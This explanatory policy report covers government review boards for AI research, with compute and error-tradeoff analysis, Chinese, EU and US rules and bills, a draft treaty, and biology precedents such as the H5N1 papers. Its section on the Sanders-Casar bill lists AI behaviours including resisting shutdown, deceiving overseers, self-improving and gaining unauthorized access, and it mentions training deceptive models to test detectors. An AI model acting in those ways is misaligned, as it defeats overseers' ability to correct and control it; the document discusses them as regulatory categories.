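# Government review boards for AI research: delay, misjudgement and capability work presented as safety work

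## What is a research review board, and in what ways can it fail?

A research review board is a public body whose approval scientists need to begin or continue specified kinds of research. Medicine and biology have long used such review. The idea is newer in artificial intelligence, where it comes from a worry that some research could lead to systems nobody can control, with little chance to correct the mistake afterwards. Interest grew in 2026. That July, according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to deliberately moderate how fast the most capable systems improve. A government could pace AI without a board, for instance by capping the computing power that companies devote to research, but several proposals rely on one. *Safety Features for a Centralized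 AGI Project* (2025) would give a panel of technical experts legal authority over the training of new models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have an international body sort AI research into work that states must monitor and work they must forbid.

### Permission first, or penalties afterwards

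A prior approval rule forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Much of the law instead lets people act first and answer later for any harm, through lawsuits, fines or recalls. American drug regulation moved to prior approval after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes the laws that followed. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

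Those deadlines require any board's designers to decide whether a project can go ahead if the board hasn't answered in time. If it can, an overworked board lets dangerous projects through, but if the applicant must wait for approval, the board stops harmless ones instead.

Requiring approval in advance is easiest to justify when nobody could repair the damage. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, argues that evaluating extreme AI risks after the event is useless when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Fines also depend on a court still being able to collect them. But prior approval burdens everyone who applies, including the many whose work would have hurt nobody. Penalties mostly avoid this problem because liability falls on those who cause harm.

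### What the board approves

Approving research, approving a finished model and approving its release to the public are three different decisions. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring one approval before training and another before release. Before release, the regulator has a model to test. Aviation officials can likewise put a prototype aircraft through load tests and test flights, and drug reviewers can read the results of trials on thousands of patients. Before training, a company would submit details of the planned model, a timetable, estimates of its likely capabilities and proof of its security measures. The proposal intervenes this early because a trained model is, in effect, a computer file, which a thief can copy and its owner can use inside the company without ever releasing it.

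Approval of research happens even earlier, when there may be no model and perhaps no method that works, only a plan and some reasons to expect a result. The number of applications is also harder to limit. *Certified Safe* would keep the regulator's caseload small by covering only models trained with more than some very large amount of computation. There is no such convenient filter for research ideas, because many of them start small.

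### From an idea to a large training run

Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, distinguishes two meanings: the total number of arithmetic operations in a piece of work, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and hardware capacity, the number of operations the available chips can perform each second. The distinction matters to a regulator because a small cluster running for months can perform as many operations as a large one running for a day.

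Researchers usually test a new idea on a small model first. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in the initial training of two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original papers. About half would have been possible on eight or fewer H100s, a type of specialized AI chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, was developed through experiments on single machines with eight older chips. These figures leave out failed attempts and most later testing at scale, so the research used more compute in total. Among innovations that needed appreciable compute, the amount grew by a factor of about two and a half each year.

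Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that many ideas that work in small experiments scale poorly, and that the benefit of several very important innovations depends on the size of the training run. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment on larger models before anyone commits to a final training run. The final run starts with a long stage called pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. A later stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves.

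AI companies spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide margins, but all three put final runs well below half of spending.

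The size of individual runs also varies by stage. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) breaks down the compute used to develop one model, Moshi. Only pre-training included runs of more than five GPU-years (a GPU-year is one processor working for a year). In post-training, runs of less than one GPU-year used 60% of the compute. A board that looked only at very large runs would have seen little of the post-training work.

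### Capability, safety and dual use

Capability research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less compute. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting systems to pursue the aims their designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. A single project can be both, because capability research is defined by its effect and safety research by its purpose.

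Research done for safety can also produce a gain in general capability, called a capability side effect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts as safety research both audits and tests for dangerous capabilities and work on specifying a system's purpose and checking that the system fulfils it. Progress on the latter makes a product better as well as safer. Policy documents still often treat safety and capability research as separate. For example, the next edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), calls for investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with advancing capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and doubts that a regulator could easily tell the parts apart.

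Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The concern with such research is what other people could do with the findings. A study of how models deceive their testers would help both someone designing a better test and someone trying to beat it.

### One proposal, from submission to appeal

Suppose researchers at a company have a new method for training models to follow instructions. For each request, a second model writes a checklist of what a good answer must do, and the model being trained earns a reward for every item it satisfies. The method works on a small model, and the team now wants to try it on one ten times larger and, if that goes well, on the company's best model. The team calls this safety research, and there is some truth in that, because a model that reliably obeys "do not delete any files" is safer than one that does not, but such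 a model is also better at nearly every other job a customer might give it.

This invented proposal could plausibly combine features of AI governance proposals with the practice of institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects in the United States under federal rules.

The team first submits a plan describing the method, the models, the compute at each stage, the results so far and who will see the new ones. Scher discusses compulsory registration of this sort for organizations whose ordinary work is close to forbidden research, but claims only modest value for it. Registration would mainly stop people from breaking the rules by accident. It would also make violations harder to excuse, since a team could hardly explain an unregistered project as an innocent misunderstanding.

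Officials then decide whether the proposal falls outside the board's remit, may proceed under monitoring, or is forbidden by law. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, restricted research includes improvements to general training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities. The checklist method is general, but officials must predict whether its effect would be significant before the large experiment has taken place.

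If the proposal needs full review, it goes to experts, who ask how much the method would improve a frontier model, how easily others could copy it and what it would do for safety. Their best evidence is the result on the small model, but such results are often misleading about larger models.

The board now decides whether the study can go ahead. The FDA's rules for institutional review boards, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), allow a board to approve a study, require changes to it or disapprove it. Unless the review is expedited, a majority of the members present at a meeting must approve the study, and at least one member present must have mainly nonscientific concerns. Boards reviewing AI research are likely to require changes often. A board might let the team train the larger model but require it to keep the method out of the company's best model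 until the board has seen the results.

A board continues to oversee research after approving it. Under eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, a board may withdraw approval when researchers don't follow its requirements. An AI board would want records of the compute the team used and tests of the model during training, so it could step in if the larger model proved far more capable than the team had predicted.

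A research team can contest a board's refusal. Kutztown University's *Review of Research*, which reproduces the federal rule, requires the board to give written reasons for a refusal and to let the investigator respond in person or in writing. That response goes to the same board that refused. A full appeal would put the case before a different body, but it would take more time and require a second set of experts.

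### The two errors

However careful its procedure, the board can make a false approval, which permits research it should have blocked, or a false refusal, which blocks or delays research it should have permitted.

| | Research the board should permit | Research the board should block |
|---|---|---|
| **Board permits it** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Board blocks or delays it** | False refusal | Correct refusal |

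Without more evidence, a board can usually avoid blocking proposals it should permit only by permitting more that it should block, and vice versa. For example, a board might receive 100 proposals, of which it should permit 80 and block 20. Reviewers don't know which are which, and can only give each proposal an informative but imperfect risk score from 1 to 5.

| Risk score | Proposals the board should permit | Proposals the board should block |
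|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |

If the board blocks every proposal that scores 4 or more, it makes 10 false refusals and 7 false approvals. If it lowers the cutoff to 3, false approvals fall to 3, but false refusals rise to 25. If it blocks only at 5, false refusals fall to 2, but false approvals rise to 13. No cutoff eliminates both kinds of error, because some harmful proposals get the same scores as harmless ones.

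The right cutoff depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that the board should block a given proposal, *A* the harm from a false approval and *R* the harm from a false refusal. Blocking is the better choice when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *R* / (*A* + *R*). If the two harms are equal, the board should block only above 50%, which in this example means only proposals that score 5. If a false approval is nine times as harmful, the cutoff drops to 10% and the board should block proposals that score 3 or more. If it is 99 times as harmful, the cutoff is 1% and the review amounts to a ban, because even among proposals that score 1, one in 31 is harmful. Anyone who thinks a single false approval could be catastrophic has to either accept something close to a ban or explain how reviewers could get much better evidence.

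Better evidence reduces both errors at once by separating the two groups of scores. But in research, the most useful evidence often comes from running the experiment under review. A board can partly solve this problem by approving work in stages, as drug regulators do when animal studies precede human trials. Each stage takes time, and delaying research that deserved approval is itself a false refusal.

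Harm from a wrong approval is also easier to see than harm from a wrong refusal. The people killed by Elixir Sulfanilamide could be identified, and their deaths changed the law. When a useful drug never reaches the market, there is no such record of who was harmed, so regulators have a reason to prefer refusal. That pressure may be weaker in AI research, where a wrong approval can also be hard to notice. If a board wrongly approved the checklist method, the only result might be that dozens of later models were each somewhat more capable, with no single event that anyone could trace back to the decision.

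Any board of this kind faces three difficulties. Expert review may be too slow for a field whose methods change within months. A board that rules on hundreds of proposals may let through several harmful ones even if the chance of error on each one looks tolerable. Applicants who know that safety research gets easier treatment have a reason to present capability research as safety research.

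## Which laws and proposals would let a government approve or block AI research?

Of the three largest AI regulators, only China requires outside experts to review some AI research before it begins. The European Union exempts most research from its AI law. The United States has no approval requirement, although members of Congress have proposed several. Most of those proposals cover models, but they could still block research, because a team that is not allowed to train a large model cannot run experiments on one.

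### China's two rounds of review

China's *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review* took effect on a trial basis in December 2023 and apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organization that does AI research in an ethically sensitive area must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, with members who know the science, ethics and law. Researchers submit their plan, an assessment of its risks and the steps they will take to control those risks. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the work, require changes or refuse it. If the work involves algorithms, the committee considers whether their design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

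Research on a short official list needs a second review. The list includes three kinds of AI work: systems that can mobilize public opinion or steer social attitudes, highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health, and human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health. A local government or the responsible ministry convenes a panel of outside experts, which normally has another 30 days to review the work. The organization's own committee then decides in line with the panel's opinion. In an emergency, both reviews together should take no more than 72 hours. Committees check on approved work at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list.

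Research that needs approval cannot start until the committee grants it, and the committee can extend its own deadline, so a slow review delays the work. Penalties come mostly from other laws. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules that apply the same structure, including the second review, specifically to AI.

China's list focuses on social influence and physical safety, and does not include gains in general capability. A company planning to release a chatbot built with the checklist method might well need the second review, because a popular chatbot can sway public opinion. But the experts would have no particular reason to ask how much the method would improve frontier models. China's system shows that a state can require expert review of AI research and set deadlines for it, but offers little evidence on whether experts can recognize research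 that might lead to uncontrollable AI.

### The European research exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts most research. Article 2 excludes AI systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any other system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The second exclusion matters more for frontier AI because it covers commercial laboratories as well as universities.

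A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ operations of training compute (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), or of learning that it will. The notice doesn't start an approval process, and training can continue. The research exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Before trying out certain high-risk systems on the public, such as software that screens job applicants, a company must send a test plan to a national authority. If the authority hasn't replied after 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

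That default is the reverse of China's. It suits the tests it governs, because an authority can, for example, halt a trial of hiring software and compensate the applicants. It would be much less suitable for research with irreversible consequences. The Act also does little to regulate what happens inside a company before launch. If a developer used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, most of the Act's duties would not yet apply.

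### American bills that review finished models

American developers can currently choose whether to share frontier models with the government before release. This voluntary process dates from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An earlier bipartisan bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have gone further by creating an AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

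The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry and cyber operations. Before deploying one, a developer would have to run an evaluation designed by the Office and submit the results with a written notice. The head of the Office, an under secretary with national security experience, could open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. The under secretary would judge whether the developer had done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without the model. The bill barred the Office from requiring evaluations for any other risk, such as loss of human control.

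The under secretary did not have to review every model, and if the Office did not respond, the developer could go ahead. The bill made it a crime only to knowingly deploy a prohibited model, with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison. Breaking the bill's other requirements carried separate fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer who received a prohibition was entitled to an explanation and could ask for a new review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Either could take another 90 days, so a developer might not win a challenge until six months after the original notice.

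The bill would not have required approval for research. It defined deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model, so a developer could have trained a model and used it internally without permission. The bill would have affected work before deployment mainly through compulsory standards for cybersecurity and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which developers would have had to apply during training.

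A second proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but gives the job to the Department of Energy, according to LegisLetter's summary. The department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests advanced systems for dangerous behavior. Developers would have to supply details of a model's training and architecture, and the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki forbids deployment by anyone who has not complied. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in the Romney bill. This bill also would take effect after most of the research on a model is over.

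### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place.

The definition of superintelligence changed while the sponsors were preparing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their later release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. The later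 definition is narrower because a model that only equals people at many tasks would no longer qualify on performance alone.

The precursor ban would probably matter sooner. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a Spanish account of the bill, lists six traits:

- substantially accelerating AI research
- gaining unauthorized access to protected infrastructure
- resisting shutdown
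- helping to create nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- improving itself autonomously
- using deception to evade human oversight

According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them, and would also cover use inside a company.

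Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, because the first trait covers any capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate such research. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both can be right if the bill would ban the strongest models but allow weaker chatbots. Reason has the better argument about the strongest models. It cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research and development. A court might still find that this neither automates research nor accelerates it "greatly".

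The pause uses a simpler test, applying to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the government would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already public. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the pause would last until the department existed and had issued its safety rules, so Congress would prolong it by delaying the department's funding.

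After that, companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models. They would submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. An advisory board would give scientific and technical advice, but the department would write the rules and make the decisions. The requirement to submit a plan before development comes closer to prior approval of research than anything else in these American bills. Its effect would depend on rules not yet written, including how much detail a plan needs and whether a company must file a new one when an experiment changes direction.

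#### Where safety research would stand

Teknofilo reports one exception to the pause that would help safety researchers. They could modify an advanced system to remove a precursor capability or make the system inoperative. A team could therefore train a large model to stop deceiving its overseers. Better instruction-following alone would not justify using the checklist method on the company's best model. The team might argue that the exception covers the experiment because an obedient model is less likely to resist shutdown. Officials would then have to decide whether that was the purpose of the work or whether the team had only described it that way to get approval.

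The precursor ban could block some safety research even on small models. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so that they can test whether their methods detect the deception. The ban, as press accounts describe it, has no compute threshold, so it appears to cover these models too. The pause restricts training and modification, so it would not affect interpretability work that only examines an existing model. But the researchers would still have to possess the model, which would be illegal if it showed a listed trait.

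The penalties make these uncertainties more serious. Decision-makers at authorized companies, and anyone outside them, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. Other employees of authorized companies could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry, so an outside academic could be punished more harshly than a junior engineer at one of these companies. Companies could lose their authorization and forfeit assets and intellectual property, although they could appeal. Because the standard is recklessness, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to create a forbidden trait. A cautious lawyer might tell a laboratory to drop an experiment whose result was hard to predict, even if the department would have allowed it.

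The bill is far from becoming law. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions were both still in committee after the November elections. Sanders plans to revive the proposal when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it could win some Republican support. Such a bill would drop much of the new bureaucracy but would still need to define the research it forbids. The present bill uses "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

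### Article VIII of the draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would regulate research most directly. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. An executive council, initially made up of those two countries, would govern the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

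The treaty's limits on training are far lower than those in the American bills. Countries would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal under the treaty, but the model would fall below the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

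Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because limits on computing power would not be enough. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit on compute permits stronger models each year. Much of this research also needs little hardware. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and under their proposal anyone could keep twice that many outside a monitored facility.

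Article VIII of the draft treaty has a Research Controls division classify two kinds of research as either controlled (monitored) or prohibited: research that advances toward superintelligence, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. A method for training a large model across hundreds of small, scattered clusters could fall into the second group even if the resulting model were harmless, because inspectors rely on finding chips in large concentrations. Narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis, are exempt.

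Unlike the review board in the checklist example, the division would mainly define categories, and research outside them could proceed without an application. That saves a great deal of reviewing, but someone still has to decide which category a project belongs to, and the researcher will usually do so first. Governments would look for violations by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, among other methods. Countries would punish individuals under national law, and states that refused to cooperate could face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition itself could disrupt a dangerous project.

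The treaty is meant to delay superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers solve the main problems of alignment. But some of the work that might solve them, including better ways to train models to do what people intend, also improves general training methods. If the division prohibited all such work, the delay would achieve less, but a broad exemption for alignment would give capability researchers an obvious way around the ban. The draft's exemption for narrow applications doesn't solve this problem, because alignment methods are usually most valuable when they work on general models.

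Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and end America's technological lead. They prefer an international agreement to a national one partly because they estimate that, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Some critics of the Sanders and Casar bill, including people in the industry, also object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

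### Pacing, and the research that would continue

Many people who would not support a ban want the government to be able to slow AI down. AI company employees called for this in their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have called for more government oversight, which has put them at odds with President Trump, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described a gradual approach, in which limits on how intelligent models may be would rise as safety techniques improve.

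Under OpenAI's version, safety research has to continue while capability is limited, because the limit rises only when safety progresses. Stopping all research would therefore leave the limit in place. Limiting only large training runs would let researchers keep finding more efficient methods, which companies could use all at once when the limit rose. The first large models after a pause might then be a bigger jump than any the industry had made before, which is close to the opposite of what pacing is meant to achieve.

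Automation makes the choice harder. Until recently a government could have slowed capability research by moving people and chips to other work. If AI agents do much of the research, the same agents can improve training methods and test models for deception, so restricting them slows both kinds of work. If a government allows the agents only for safety research, somebody must check what each project is really for, and the company running the agents has a commercial interest in what the check finds.

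A cap on each company's research compute would avoid some of this sorting, but the company would then decide how much of its compute went to safety research. Governments that don't trust companies with that decision need a way to approve or protect particular projects, and so end up with something like a review board even if they only wanted to slow the industry down.

The table compares the schemes. "Research" means experiments and development work, and "models" means the training or release of particular systems.

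| Scheme | Status | Approval of research | Approval of models | If the authority does not act | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's ethics review measures | In force since December 2023 | Yes, by an ethics committee, with outside experts for listed work | Not under these measures | Research waits | Mostly set by other laws |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, except for some real-world tests of high-risk systems | No approval needed to train a general-purpose model | Test plans usually pass after 30 days | For general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
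| AI Safety Review Office bill | Proposed December 2024, lapsed | No | Office could prohibit deployment of models above 10²⁶ operations | Deployment may proceed | 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed 2025 | No | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must comply with testing rules before deployment | Depends on the testing program | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
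| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed September 2026 | Partly, through authorization of developers and plans submitted before development | Yes, before deployment; superintelligence and precursor systems banned | Work on advanced models waits | 20 years in prison; loss of authorization and assets |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposed November 2025 | By category: monitored, prohibited or unrestricted | Required for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations; larger runs prohibited | Training that needs approval waits; unrestricted research proceeds | National penalties for individuals; sanctions against states |

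## What happened when governments reviewed dangerous research in biology?

Nobody has yet run a board like the ones in the American AI proposals, so the best evidence about how one would work comes from biology. The United States has reviewed dangerous biological experiments for half a century, mostly by attaching conditions to research grants. It has repeatedly changed who decides, which experiments they review and how strict they are.

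### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making what is called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew, for example, whether a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could infect the people who worked with it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk.

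NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning genes from the most dangerous pathogens, and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment. Committees at each university checked most projects. The national committee reviewed the novel and doubtful ones and advised the NIH director, who decided. It met only a few times a year, so an unusual proposal could wait months for review.

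The rules loosened quickly because the evidence was reassuring. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, the bacterium used in most of the work, was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. Experiments designed to measure the danger found little of it. In 1978 NIH lowered its containment requirements and exempted whole classes of experiment, and in 1982 it replaced the bans with case-by-case review. By then most projects needed only a local committee's approval, or none. The national committee kept its caseload manageable by no longer reviewing individual experiments of a given kind once it had evidence about the whole class. A few requirements survive. Scientists at NIH-funded institutions still need the NIH director's approval before they deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria, according to *Public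 Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

Experiments could be delayed even after the committee approved them. In 1982 University of California scientists asked to spray potato plants with bacteria they had modified to reduce frost damage. The committee and NIH took less than a year to approve the field trial. Activists then sued, arguing that NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and a federal judge blocked the trial in May 1984. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in April 1987.

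The committee also reviewed proposals to put new genes into patients. The FDA was reviewing the same trials, so in 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve them and left it only to discuss novel ones in public. Two years later, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial that the committee had reviewed in 1995. NIH then looked at other trials using the same type of virus and found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. A board that approves work on conditions depends on researchers to report such events. NIH ended the committee's gene therapy reviews in 2019.

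### The bird flu papers

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Much of it is harmless, and the disputes concern experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. NIH had partly funded both projects. No federal rule had required anyone to ask beforehand whether the result might start a pandemic.

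The national review began after the papers had been submitted to the journals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only give advice, carried it out. In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous recommendation that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board changed its position on March 30, 2012, voting unanimously for full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

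By March, Fouchier's revised paper had made it clearer to the board that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. The government had also failed to find a workable way to give the details to flu researchers and health officials while keeping them from everybody else, which made partial publication less attractive. These were respectable reasons for the board to change its mind, but the experiments had not changed since December. The verdict depended on how the researchers described them and on whether the government could limit who saw the details. Even a firm refusal would have left the altered viruses in two laboratories, and the people who worked there would still have known the methods.

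Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped this kind of work voluntarily. They announced a 60-day halt in January 2012, but it lasted a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two documents with new rules a month after the halt ended. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, would now review some H5N1 proposals before NIH funded them.

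### A pause, then three reviews in five years

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Accidents that summer had added to the alarm, although none involved gain-of-function work. Government scientists had sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, and others had found vials of live smallpox virus in an FDA cold room.

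NIH identified 21 projects that contained experiments subject to the pause, and later let about half of them continue while the rest waited for a policy. The biosecurity board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework that December, which ended the pause after 38 months. The government spent almost all of that time deciding how to review research rather than reviewing it.

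Under the 2017 framework, the agency funding a project had to refer it to the department if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. A multidisciplinary group then judged the proposal against eight criteria. These required sound science, a pathogen that was a credible source of a future pandemic, benefits that justified the risks, and no safer method that would answer the question equally well. They also covered the laboratory's ability to do the work safely, plans for communicating the results, continuing oversight, and ethics. The group's recommendation did not bind the funding agency.

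By September 2022, nearly five years later, the department had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. In 2018 it cleared two bird flu projects that NIH had first funded in 2013 and that the pause had interrupted. It found the third proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, but the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen, and NIH funded the revised version. That change may be the framework's most useful result, because the scientists pursued their question with less danger.

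GAO found that the department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The department's reviewers saw only the proposals that a funding agency chose to refer, so an agency that read the phrase narrowly could keep a project from them without breaking any rule. GAO asked for a written standard. It also asked the department to tell the public more about who took part in the reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had done neither by December 2025, almost three years later.

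### Boston University's hybrid virus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid, or chimeric, coronavirus. They had put the Omicron variant's spike protein on the original strain of the COVID-19 virus to find out which part of Omicron made it milder. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. Newspapers reported that scientists had made a deadlier COVID.

Both sides had a point. The original strain killed every mouse in the same experiment, so the hybrid was less lethal than a virus that had already spread around the world. But the hybrid was much more dangerous than Omicron, which killed none of the mice, and it had the spike protein that helped Omicron escape people's existing immunity. Whether the team had "enhanced" a pathogen depended on which parent strain the hybrid was compared with. The researchers could not have known the death rate beforehand.

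The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work. NIH had not reviewed it, and NIH officials said they first learned of the work from the paper. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them, because NIH grants had supported the laboratory's tools and techniques but had not paid for these experiments. *Nature* published the study in January 2023.

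A list of named pathogens would not have settled the matter either. In November 2021 the government had added certain coronavirus hybrids to its list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to possess. According to GAO, the entry covers SARS-CoV-2 deliberately altered to carry virulence genes from the 2003 SARS virus. The Boston virus did not fit that description, because both of its parts came from SARS-CoV-2.

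### The policy of 2024 and the order of 2025

NIH had already asked the biosecurity board in February 2022 to reconsider the rules. The new policy, released in May 2024, combined the rules for dual-use research with those for potential pandemic pathogens. Researchers and their universities would first decide whether a project fell into either category, and the most dangerous projects would then go to the funding agency and its parent department. More experiments would need special review than before, though fewer than under an earlier draft, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it was clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would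 not get detailed information about the risky projects.

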